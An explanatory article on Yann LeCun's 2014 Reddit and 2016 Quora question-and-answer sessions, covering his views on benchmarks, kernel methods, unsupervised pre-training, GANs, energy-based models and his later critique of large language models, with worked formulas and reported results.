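# Yann LeCun's answers on Reddit in 2014 and on Quora in 2016

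## The two sessions and how LeCun judged other people's research

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who works on neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting many numerical weights as they work through examples. He answered questions from the public on Reddit on 15 May 2014 and on Quora, a question-and-answer site, on 28 July 2016. On both dates he directed Facebook's AI research laboratory, FAIR, and held a chair at New York University. He has since left Facebook, now called Meta. The author note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a post he holds alongside his New York University chair.

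Much of what he discussed depends on the difference between two ways of training a program. In supervised learning, people label examples with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "cat", and the program learns to reproduce the labels. In unsupervised learning, the program is meant to find structure in data without labels. The 2016 session also covered existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and his answer on that subject was the one that made a newspaper headline.

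### What survives of the sessions

In a Reddit AMA ("Ask me anything"), a guest announces a time, readers post questions, and the guest answers whichever ones he likes. LeCun's took place on 15 May 2014, according to *Reddit, Meetups* (2014), a Nuit Blanche blog post from the next day. FastML's editors picked answers by hand and sorted them by topic for *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, the longest selection from the thread. Yuret's *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* (2014), posted three days after the thread, contains ten excerpts chosen for students of machine learning.

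KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* compares the session's format to an AMA and prints three questions with excerpts from the answers. *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, in the London business paper City AM, covers other answers, on rival companies and danger from AI.

All four sources are selections, so they can't show whether LeCun left a subject out or how often he returned to it. They are good evidence that he wrote a given sentence, especially for 2014, where the passages on brain-inspired AI, error rates and kernel methods match word for word in FastML and Yuret. The two 2016 write-ups share no passage, so each quotation from that session has only one source. The questions are often missing too. FastML omits most of them, so readers may not be able to tell whether a curt answer was a reply to a rude question.

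The choice of excerpts can also change the tone. Yuret includes LeCun's answer that the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins had the right ideas but had underestimated how hard they were to carry out. FastML prints that answer, followed by two much harsher ones that Yuret leaves out.

### Deep learning after ImageNet

By the spring of 2014, LeCun's side was winning a long argument over deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, each building on the features that the layer below has picked out. LeCun specialised in convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across a whole image so that they can recognise an edge or an eye wherever it appears. In 2012, a convolutional network built at the University of Toronto won the annual contest on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, by a wide margin. Deep learning was also overtaking other methods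 in speech recognition.

In the answers that FastML collected, LeCun said that the successes in images and speech all came from purely supervised training. He credited them largely to bigger datasets and to graphics processors fast enough to train gigantic networks. Before that, he recalled, computer vision specialists had paid little attention to convolutional networks, even though his group held records in pedestrian detection, face detection, road-sign recognition and several other tasks. He said the networks did only passably on the field's standard tests, except in face detection and handwriting, because training sets such as Caltech-101 and PASCAL were too small. Until the year before the AMA, the main vision conferences had rarely accepted papers on the method. He said he bore no grudge, since "in the end people are swayed by results".

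### Asking for the error rate

That history partly explains his blunt advice about people who claim to have solved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, or to have worked out how the brain works. "Ask them what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet," he wrote. He jokingly exempted Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto researcher whose group had won the 2012 contest.

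MNIST is a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A program's error rate is the share of test digits it misreads, and by 2014 good networks misread well under one percent. ImageNet is much harder. In the contest version, a program learns from more than a million photographs and must then sort new ones into a thousand categories, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. LeCun was proposing a filter, in which a system that supposedly worked like a brain had at least to manage what ordinary software could already do. He did not suggest that a low error rate on MNIST was a sign of general intelligence, and it was not, because good networks already had one.

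He had in mind the people at Numenta and Vicarious. Hawkins, who had made his name with handheld computers, founded Numenta to build software modelled on the neocortex, and called the approach hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). Vicarious was a start-up with similar ambitions, co-founded by Dileep George, who had worked with Hawkins. LeCun agreed that future AI systems would be hierarchical and use prediction over time, and said some of his colleagues had thought so for decades. But he thought the step from these ideas to a working algorithm was missing. He also asked whether HTM minimised an objective function, a single number that measures how badly a system performs and that training reduces. As far as he could tell, nobody had shown HTM coming near the state of the art on any serious task, and he thought Hawkins's fame had earned it more publicity than it deserved. He still considered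 Vicarious "mostly hype" because it had published nothing about its technology, its principals had no great record of success, and its one demonstration performed well below a standard convolutional network.

The thread soon reached the mailing list for NuPIC, Numenta's open-source software, where some subscribers accepted part of LeCun's criticism. One found the comments more honest than rude and said that HTM was still unproven; he wanted volunteers to run it on well-known benchmarks. Another agreed that it needed benchmarks but thought LeCun had named the wrong ones for the time being. MNIST and ImageNet consist of still images, whereas Numenta had built its system to learn patterns that unfold over time, so a fair test needed data in which time mattered. A third proposed Atari video games, on which the London company DeepMind had just done very well with a convolutional network. A fourth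 pointed out that DeepMind's program played poorly at games such as Pitfall, where events depend on much earlier ones, and thought that this might be an opportunity for NuPIC.

The complaint about still images is reasonable, and LeCun was in a poor position to dismiss it. He had just described how unsuitable test sets hid the merits of convolutional networks for years. He had also helped to assemble MNIST, and by his own account convolutional networks had always held the record on it. His list of the important problems of the next five to ten years began with signals that unfold over time, which neither of his two benchmarks contains. But even when convolutional networks were out of favour, they held records on other tasks, and from 1996 a commercial system that used one was reading bank cheques. Asking for a different benchmark would be a good answer to LeCun only if the NuPIC subscribers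 then reported a score on it, and they were still discussing which test to try.

He applied much the same standard to theory. Mathematicians can prove upper limits on the error a learning method will make on new data, but LeCun thought all such bounds were useless in practice, including those for the methods he favoured. He required only that a method minimise some objective function and have some limit on its capacity to fit arbitrary data. Beyond that, he cared about how well it worked on the problem at hand and how wide a range of problems it worked on.

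Hence his coolness towards kernel methods, above all the support vector machine, which had been the more fashionable technique for much of the previous two decades. A kernel machine classifies a new input $x$ by computing

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i) + b,$$

where the $x_i$ are the training examples, $K$ is a measure of similarity that the designer usually fixes in advance, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. In other words, the machine compares the input with stored examples and adds up the weighted matches. LeCun called this "glorified template matching": one layer of templates, one layer of sums, and no way to learn the layered features that a deep network learns.

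He was equally unimpressed by the best-known principle of support vector machines, which is to choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between two classes. LeCun argued that this was the same thing as what statisticians already called L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of a model's weights, with "cute math" attached. With the usual scaling, the margin has width $2/\lVert w \rVert$, where $w$ is the vector of weights that defines the boundary, so widening the margin means shrinking $\lVert w \rVert^2$, the quantity that L2 regularisation penalises.

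LeCun knew the subject well. His colleagues at Bell Labs had invented the support vector machine down the corridor from him, and he later became the boss of one of the inventors, Vladimir Vapnik. He said he liked kernel methods as a general tool for classification, but he objected that they fell far behind on harder image problems unless someone designed the features by hand.

LeCun was warmer towards his allies in deep learning, Hinton's group in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, and called both groups strong. But he criticised one of the Toronto group's favourite models, the Boltzmann machine, which learns a probability distribution and usually needs repeated random sampling to do so. He said that it was a beautifully simple concept but did not scale well, and that he hated sampling.

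### Research in secret

Two years later a Quora user asked which of the big technology companies led in AI research. In his answer, as City AM reported it, LeCun judged the laboratories by how ambitious they were and where their people were going, and this time he gave no error rates. He said Microsoft had done good work on speech, and on handwriting in the early 2000s, but was losing a lot of staff to Facebook and Google. Its recent efforts seemed to him less ambitious than those at FAIR or DeepMind, which Google had bought. He said several leading researchers had left Google Brain, Google's other AI group, for DeepMind, OpenAI or FAIR. Apple was "not a player in the AI research circuit" because of its secrecy.

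He was judging laboratories he competed with to hire researchers, and he ranked his own near the top. That is a reason for caution about the ranking, though outsiders could check the movement of staff.

Discussing Apple, LeCun made a general claim: "You simply cannot do leading-edge research in secret." He added that work nobody could publish was not research, and was at best "technology development". The second remark is close to a definition, and it rules out any counterexample to the first, because a secret discovery would not count as research however good it was.

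LeCun's argument about hiring is easier to test. He told an audience in London that FAIR required its scientists to publish, according to Shead's *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds*. A scientist's career depends on intellectual impact, he said, and a company that forbids its scientists to say what they are doing ruins their careers. Richard Zemel, a Toronto professor, had made a similar criticism of Apple, telling Bloomberg that the company was "completely out of the loop". Yet Apple hired Russ Salakhutdinov, one of the two Toronto researchers LeCun had singled out in the AMA, as its director of AI research. One appointment does not refute the argument, but it does show that secrecy hindered recruiting without preventing it.

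The broader claim looks weaker now. In 2026 the technology site VKTR described leading AI research as increasingly happening behind closed corporate doors. If that is right, people can do leading-edge work in secret, and only the definition in LeCun's sentence still holds.

### AMI Labs by the same two tests

LeCun now has his own company, AMI, which can be judged by the same standards. It develops world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026), dated 10 March, announced $1.03 billion in funding for a vision of "universally intelligent systems". It listed many investors but gave no experimental results, and in June it was still the only entry on the company's updates page. A reader following LeCun's 2014 advice would have noticed that the company had a famous founder and a lot of money but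 had reported no error rate. The comparison with Vicarious is unfair in one respect, because LeCun had complained that Vicarious disclosed nothing about its technology, while AMI's researchers had been publishing on their approach for years under earlier employers, including Meta.

AMI Labs says on its website that it will work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source", and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes it as an alternative to increasingly closed laboratories. The clearest sign that AMI is serious about openness came in October 2026 with *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning in several stages, from coarse to fine. All five authors, including LeCun, list AMI as an affiliation, and they link to their code. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes this as a change, because most earlier papers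 by AMI's staff still showed ties to previous employers.

The same article wrongly treats a second paper from that week, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), as part of a package from AMI. *RoboJEPA* lists affiliations with FAIR, the Meta laboratory LeCun had left, and with academic groups in Montreal, but none with AMI. The mistake is understandable, since one of the senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, was joining AMI at about that time. Zholus and colleagues released every trained model along with the code for training and for running the robots, making this one of the month's most complete releases in LeCun's line of research.

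*H-JEPA* also reports the kind of number LeCun used to demand. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 73% of trials with three levels of planning, against 18% with one. Zhang and colleagues also report that the three-level version did badly on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to give it enough training data. But their main comparisons are with two earlier models of the same family, so the scores show little about how the approach compares with its rivals, the comparison on which LeCun had criticized Vicarious. The tasks all involve acting over time, which is what the researchers built the system to do, so they tested it in the way the NuPIC subscriber had asked for in 2014.

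AMI publishes, so by LeCun's 2016 rule it does research. How much it keeps secret is harder to say, because a list of papers doesn't show unpublished work. Its commitment to publishing also looks looser than the rule LeCun described at FAIR, where publication was compulsory. According to VKTR, AMI says it will publish its findings and release substantial portions of its code, which leaves the company to decide whether to release the rest.

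## Unsupervised learning and language in the 2014 answers

LeCun called unsupervised learning the future of the field, though he said the recent successes in images and speech had not come from it. In the answers that FastML collected, he recalled that early results with unlabelled data had revived interest in representation learning, in which a program learns for itself which features of the data to use. Supervised training then took over. It suited speech especially well, he said, because speech had enormous amounts of data and a very large number of categories.

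LeCun knew of a few applications where pre-training, a first round of training without labels, still helped. These applications tended to have few labelled examples, or labels that carried little information. He also thought video and language would need unsupervised learning. He wrote that "everyone agrees that the future is in unsupervised learning", but that few people believed they had found a good way to do it.

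LeCun listed four uses for unsupervised learning: learning features, exploring or visualising data, compressing data, and synthesising new data. Only the first interested him. He said unsupervised learning was generally a means to an end, so anyone who wanted features for a classifier should judge them by how well the classifier worked.

### The pedestrian detector

His example of successful pre-training came from his own laboratory. In *Pedestrian Detection with Unsupervised Multi-Stage Feature Learning*, Sermanet, Kavukcuoglu, LeCun and a colleague (2012) trained a convolutional network to find people in photographs. They presented the work at a leading vision conference in 2013. They used INRIA, a small collection of pictures, which they expanded to 21,845 training samples by mirroring, shifting and rescaling the people in it. Each label recorded only whether a sample showed a pedestrian.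 Bengio, LeCun and Hinton point out in *Deep Learning for AI* that a label that picks one of $N$ categories carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. A pedestrian label therefore carries at most one bit, and a label from ImageNet's thousand categories carries at most about ten.

During pre-training the program ignored the labels and tried to rebuild each image $x$ from a dictionary $\mathcal{D}$ of small patterns. It looked for the patterns and the coefficients $z$ that minimise

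$$\lVert x - \mathcal{D}z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt image matches the original. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, so that each image is made of a few patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect. Solving for $z$ separately for each image is slow, so the program also learned a layer of filters that estimates $z$ in one step. The researchers then trained a second layer in the same way on the output of the first, put a classifier on top, and trained the whole network with labels.

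They also tried a change to the wiring, which sent the first layer's output straight to the classifier so that it could use fine detail as well as overall shape. Testing each idea alone and then both together gave these error rates:

| Training | Standard wiring | First layer also wired to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 23.39% | 17.29% |
| Pre-training, then labels | 17.1% | 10.55% |

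Sermanet and colleagues call these figures error rates, but the lowest one matches their score for pedestrians more than 100 pixels tall. That score is the average share of pedestrians the detector misses as the number of false alarms allowed per image rises from zero to one, rather than a simple count of mistakes. On the less restricted test, pre-training lowered the same measure from 26.7% to 19.8% with standard wiring, and from 19.5% to 12.0% with the extra connections.

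So pre-training removed between a quarter and two fifths of the error, which is the "big improvement" LeCun claimed. But the researchers pre-trained without labels on the same INRIA images that they later used with labels. The experiment therefore shows that a program could learn more from a small dataset, but does not test the larger hope that it could learn from a huge unlabelled one. The new wiring helped about as much as pre-training. A rival detector called VeryFast still did slightly better on INRIA, with an error of 10.3% against 12.0%.

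Layer-by-layer pre-training soon fell out of use. Bengio and colleagues explain that it had made deep networks easier to train, but that simpler artificial neurons and better connections made it unnecessary for that purpose. Its other benefit, better performance on new data, lasted and became very important for language, where unlabelled text is plentiful.

### How large to make a network

LeCun also gave a method for choosing a network's size: "Make your network bigger and bigger until the accuracy stops increasing." He then advised regularising it heavily, which means adding constraints that stop it from memorising its examples. The last step was to make it bigger still and pre-train it without labels.

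LeCun said that starting with a network much larger than the task requires makes training easier. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, which can be pictured as moving downhill across a landscape. This fails if the landscape is like a golf course, flat except for one tiny hole. A much larger network has many equally good low points, and training easily finds one of them. The drawback is overfitting, in which the network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. To counter this, LeCun suggested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

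The scaling laws that laboratories later used to plan language models deal with a different problem. The best-known, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, has the form

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the error in predicting new text, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the amount of training text. The researchers estimated the other quantities from experiments. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger network has to make do with less text, and the law shows how to divide the money. LeCun's advice takes the dataset as given and finds the right size by trial. In the Chinchilla formula a larger network always does a little better, and overfitting never occurs, because the formula assumes a supply of fresh text.

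That assumption is now failing. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of text, and the Chinchilla law fits poorly when data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the amount of text and put no limit on computing. Enlarging the network and repeating the text eventually led to overfitting. The best results needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, which is closely related to the L2 penalty LeCun discussed when writing about support vector machines. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is tiny for a language model. Still, combining a very large network with very strong regularisation is close to the recipe LeCun gave on Reddit.

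### Four forecasts for the decade

A reader asked LeCun what the biggest applications of machine learning would be in the coming decade. He named natural language understanding, natural dialogue systems, self-driving cars, and robots ("maintenance robots and such").

LeCun was right about language understanding. Elsewhere in the thread he said that language processing was bound to follow speech and handwriting recognition, where programs had come to learn the whole task from data. Around New Year 2020, he reported in *Learning From Observation* that networks trained to fill in missing words held the records on all the major language benchmarks. He was also right about dialogue. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months it was probably the best-known application of machine learning in the world.

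The forecast about cars was half right. By 2024 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling rides in driverless cars in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco. But a "level five" car, able to drive wherever and whenever a person could, did not exist then and still does not, as LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

Factories already had plenty of mechanical arms in 2014, but the general-purpose maintenance robot LeCun expected did not arrive. At the same event, he said that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He now says that understanding language "turns out to be easy" and that understanding the real world does not. In 2014 he had listed language, video and robot control together as the next frontier,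 without suggesting that one would be solved much sooner than the others.

### Why the method worked for text

LeCun's list of promising topics for newcomers, which Yuret also printed, included unsupervised learning by prediction for sequential signals. Text is one such signal. A program can hide the next word in any sentence and try to predict it, with the hidden word serving as the right answer. Nobody has to label anything, but training otherwise proceeds as in supervised learning. LeCun calls this method self-supervised learning. A large language model (LLM) is a network trained mainly this way on a vast amount of text.

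LeCun's own illustration is a model that cannot tell whether a missing word is "cat" or "dog". Suppose the sentence is "The children took their ___ to the vet". The network computes a score $s_i$ for every word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

With an invented vocabulary of four words, the calculation might look like this:

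| Word | Score | $e^{s}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 20.09 | 66.5% |
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 24.5% |
| rabbit | 1 | 2.72 | 9.0% |
| parliament | −4 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

If the hidden word was "cat", the error is $-\ln 0.245$, or about 1.41. Training adjusts the weights so that "cat" scores higher in this context and the other words score lower. Over many sentences, the network learns how often each word fits, without having to pick a single answer. A real vocabulary might have 50,000 entries, which a computer can easily score.

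The same probabilities can also be used for compression and synthesis, two purposes LeCun had set aside in 2014. A program can store a word of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so one that predicts text well can also compress it well. Synthesis, which LeCun had said was not on his radar, made the method famous. The program draws a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, which is how chatbots write.

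Video is harder because even a greyscale frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each, has $256^{4096}$ possible versions, or about $10^{9864}$, and no computer can list a score for each. LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra wrote in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* that nobody knew an efficient way to represent uncertainty about missing frames. At New Year 2020, LeCun had thought researchers were "likely to find it soon". In their later lecture, Bengio and colleagues called the problem essentially unsolved.

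Text also has a huge number of possibilities. A passage of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possible versions. A language model handles these without listing them, by predicting one word at a time and multiplying the probabilities. Researchers can do the same with an image by breaking it into pixels or patches. LeCun's case therefore needs more than a large number of possibilities. It also needs the premise that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and that training a network to predict it is wasteful. That belief led him to JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which predicts an abstract representation of the missing data instead of the data itself.

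### LLMs as a dead end

By 2026 LeCun was arguing that the industry had committed to the wrong method. In January he warned in the New York Times that it was heading for a "dead end" (NYU, 2026). In April he said it was "complete BS" to expect LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He does not deny that LLMs are useful or that they sell.

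He made the case at length, partly through a calculation, to Gamble, an investor in his company, in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. That makes about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a modern LLM, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, and children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of it and still develop human intelligence.

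His other main argument is about planning. To act intelligently, he says, a system must predict the consequences of its actions and search among the possibilities, whereas an LLM just produces one token after another. When LLMs write out their reasoning step by step, he sees a very inefficient substitute for search. On lecture slides, LeCun (2025) gave a related objection as a formula. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

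$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n .$$

If $e$ is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never right. LeCun wrote that only a major redesign would fix this.

LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and software, where, he told Gamble, reasoning consists more or less of manipulating symbols. He repeated this in Seoul, adding that outside those two fields today's AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

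The strongest results against him fall within the exception. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's LLM, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, volunteers certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checkers had accepted it. The number theorist Rubinstein ran his own tests and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files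 compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, separately written checker found no errors.

If errors were independent and nobody could correct them, a proof of that length would need fewer than about one faulty line in 25 million to have an even chance of being sound. The formula fails here because a model that writes Lean can run the checker, find what went wrong and try again. LeCun could fairly reply that the checker supplies what he says LLMs lack, a way to find out what a step leads to before relying on it. Programmers have compilers and tests for this, but a robot in a kitchen has nothing comparable unless someone builds it a model of the kitchen.

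The proof is harder to reconcile with his definition of intelligence. He told Gamble that its true property is "to solve new problems you've not been trained to solve", and no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That is a good reason not to credit Claude with the whole proof, but it applies less to the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises Quanta Magazine's reporting that most of those results came from a single prompt.

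None of this tests what LeCun says about the physical world. At a Paris conference in July, he said LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or readings from industrial sensors, as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reported. The absence of capable household robots fits that view, but it would fit equally well if robotics were hard for every method, including his own. His company's position seems less absolute. In October one of its researchers, Quentin Garrido, proposed joining world models to vision-language-action models, according to 김's *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (2026). Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and many are built on top of a language model.

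## GANs in the 2016 answers, and his later turn away from predicting pixels

In 2014 LeCun had little interest in programs that synthesise new data. Two years later, when a Quora user asked him about recent and coming breakthroughs in deep learning, he chose generative adversarial networks (GANs), which generate new data. He called GANs and their variants "the most interesting idea in the last 10 years in ML". In a GAN, two networks train against each other. The generator makes samples, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real data. LeCun could hardly have praised GANs on Reddit, because the first paper on them, *Generative Adversarial Nets* by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), appeared on 10 June 2014, less than four weeks after his session there.

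KDnuggets prints part of the answer. A longer copy is on a Chinese developers' site, in fishexpert's *【AI头条&优质资源】深度学习近期和未来有哪些突破?*, and the two match word for word where they overlap.

### How the two networks train

LeCun described the discriminator as an energy function, which gives low values to plausible data and high values to everything else. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a single number, which should be close to zero for a real image and higher for a noisy or strange one. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $Z$ into an image. Training repeats three steps:

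1. $D$ receives a real image and adjusts its weights so that its output falls.
2. $D$ receives an image from $G$ and adjusts its weights so that its output, $D(G(Z))$, rises.
3. $G$ receives the gradient of that output, which shows how changing each pixel would change it, and adjusts its own weights so that the output falls.

As $D$ gets better at picking out generated images, $G$ has to make more convincing ones. Training needs no labels and none of the sampling that LeCun hated in Boltzmann machines.

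The original version uses probabilities. For Goodfellow and colleagues, $D(x)$ is the probability that the image $x$ is real, so real images get high values instead of low ones. The two networks compete over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] .$$

The first term is an average over real images and the second an average over generated ones. $D$ adjusts its weights to raise the sum, and $G$ to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

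$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ measure how common $x$ is among real and generated images. An image three times as common among the real ones should score 3/4. If the generator ends up matching the real distribution exactly, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image and does no better than a coin toss.

Early in training, $D$ can reject the generator's crude images with near certainty, and the formula then gives $G$ only a weak learning signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. If $D$ has the usual logistic output and gives a generated image a 1% chance of being real, this change makes the signal 99 times as strong.

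LeCun thought the probabilistic framework was considerably more complicated than it needed to be. In September 2016, Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun (2016), in *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, published a version much closer to the one he had described on Quora. It has one loss for each network:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = D(x) + \max\bigl(0,\; m - D(G(z))\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = D(G(z)).$$

The number $m$ is a margin. If $m$ is 10, a generated image with an energy of 4 adds 6 to the discriminator's loss, and one with an energy of 12 adds nothing. Without this cut-off, the discriminator could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by raising the energy of generated images. The discriminator in this version is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and the energy is the error in the rebuilt image. Zhao and colleagues trained 512 variants of their design and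 6,144 ordinary GANs on MNIST, and found that their variants trained more reliably.

A proof by Zhao and colleagues also weakens one of LeCun's reasons for liking GANs. He had written on Quora that the discriminator becomes a "contrast function", low for data and higher elsewhere, and that a classifier could use the features it learns. The proof shows that if training succeeds completely, the discriminator gives the same energy to every image that could occur in the data, but can give other images any energy up to the margin. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee any contrast once the generator has stopped making mistakes.

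They recognised the problem and gradually shrank the margin towards zero when they used the discriminator as a classifier. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, their method cut an existing classifier's error rate from 1.36% to 1.04%. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the classifier's inventors had already reported 1.09% without a GAN.

LeCun thought the generator was perhaps more interesting than the discriminator. The generator turns each list of random numbers into a realistic image, and researchers had found that they could do arithmetic on the lists. When they took the list for a man with glasses, subtracted the list for a man without glasses and added the list for a woman without glasses, the generator produced an image of a woman with glasses.

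### The blurred future

His main reason for excitement was video. Suppose that a pixel in the next frame will become +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on which way a ball bounces. If a network predicts the value $y$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y+1)^2 = y^2 + 1 .$$

Predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1. Predicting either real outcome gives an average of 2, because the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. So the network learns to predict 0, a grey that never occurs, and the whole frame comes out blurred. Using absolute error doesn't solve the problem, since every prediction between −1 and +1 then has an average error of exactly 1.

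A discriminator can learn to reject the grey because it never appears in real video. The discriminator accepts both +1 and −1, so the generator can produce either.

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, tried this on sports clips. Their generator received four frames and predicted the fifth, starting with a version 4 pixels wide and refining it at 8, 16 and 32 pixels. At each size, a discriminator was given the new frame together with the earlier ones. The researchers combined the adversarial loss with an ordinary error measure, because with the adversarial loss alone the generator could keep finding new ways to fool the discriminator without getting closer to the true frame. In some versions they also penalised errors in the differences between neighbouring pixels, which sharpens edges.

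They tested the networks on 378 clips from another collection, UCF101, and scored only the moving parts of the picture. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises 10 decibels each time the squared error falls to a tenth of its previous value.

| Method | Next frame | Frame after that |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Repeating the last frame | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 23.8 |
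| Adversarial | 30.6 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial with edge penalty | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| The same, with extra training on UCF101 | 32.0 | 28.9 |
| Optical flow | 31.6 | 28.2 |

The best network's score corresponds to a little over a third of the squared error of the network in the first row. But optical flow, an older technique that estimates how each part of the picture is moving and continues the motion, scored better than every network without extra training on UCF101.

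The bottom score is odd because the blur produced by a network trained on squared error, which averaging explains, should do well on a measure based on squared error. Instead, it did worse than repeating the last frame. Mathieu and colleagues noticed this but did not explain it. Part of the gap may come from the training, since the adversarial networks were also trained on larger patches of video and the squared-error network was not.

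On Quora, LeCun said that adversarial training solved the blurriness problem. It made the pictures sharper, but it did not give the network a way to represent uncertainty. Mathieu and colleagues found that the generator's random input made no difference and left it out, so the network predicted one future for each clip. When they fed its predictions back in to look further ahead, the pictures stayed realistic but soon looked nothing like what had happened.

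### Scoring many possible answers

Another Quora user asked about the limits of deep learning. In the answer that KDnuggets excerpted, LeCun said that a system able to reason must produce a whole set of alternative outputs, such as the different ways to translate a sentence. Energy-based models were designed for this, he said, because they give a score to every possible answer. For the bouncing ball, a suitable energy function would be

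$$E(y) = (y^2 - 1)^2 ,$$

which is 0 at both real outcomes and 1 at the grey between them. It keeps the two possibilities apart, whereas the network trained on squared error merges them.

The energies do not have to be probabilities. Converting them would require summing $e^{-E}$ over every possible output, which no computer can do for images. Skipping that step makes the model much easier to build, but the system still has to search for low-energy outputs, and for video that search is very large. LeCun pointed out that the approach was old. In the early 1990s, he and his colleagues at Bell Labs had put a form of it on top of the convolutional network in their cheque reader.

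### Diffusion, and a change of mind

GANs became famous for making pictures, especially photographs of people who do not exist. According to *Statistical inference for generative adversarial networks and other minimax problems* (2021), the original GAN paper received more than 10,000 citations in 2020. Diffusion models then overtook GANs, and image generators that reached the public in 2022, such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, used them.

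To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to real images and teach a network to remove a little of it at a time. The trained model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun explained this in terms of energy. The network learns which way to move from any noisy point to get back to the data, and following an energy function downhill would give the same direction. He and Manyika treat the diffusion model as an interesting relative of the autoencoder. Given the bouncing ball, a well-trained diffusion model ends near +1 about half the time and near −1 the other half, so it keeps both possible futures instead of blurring them together.

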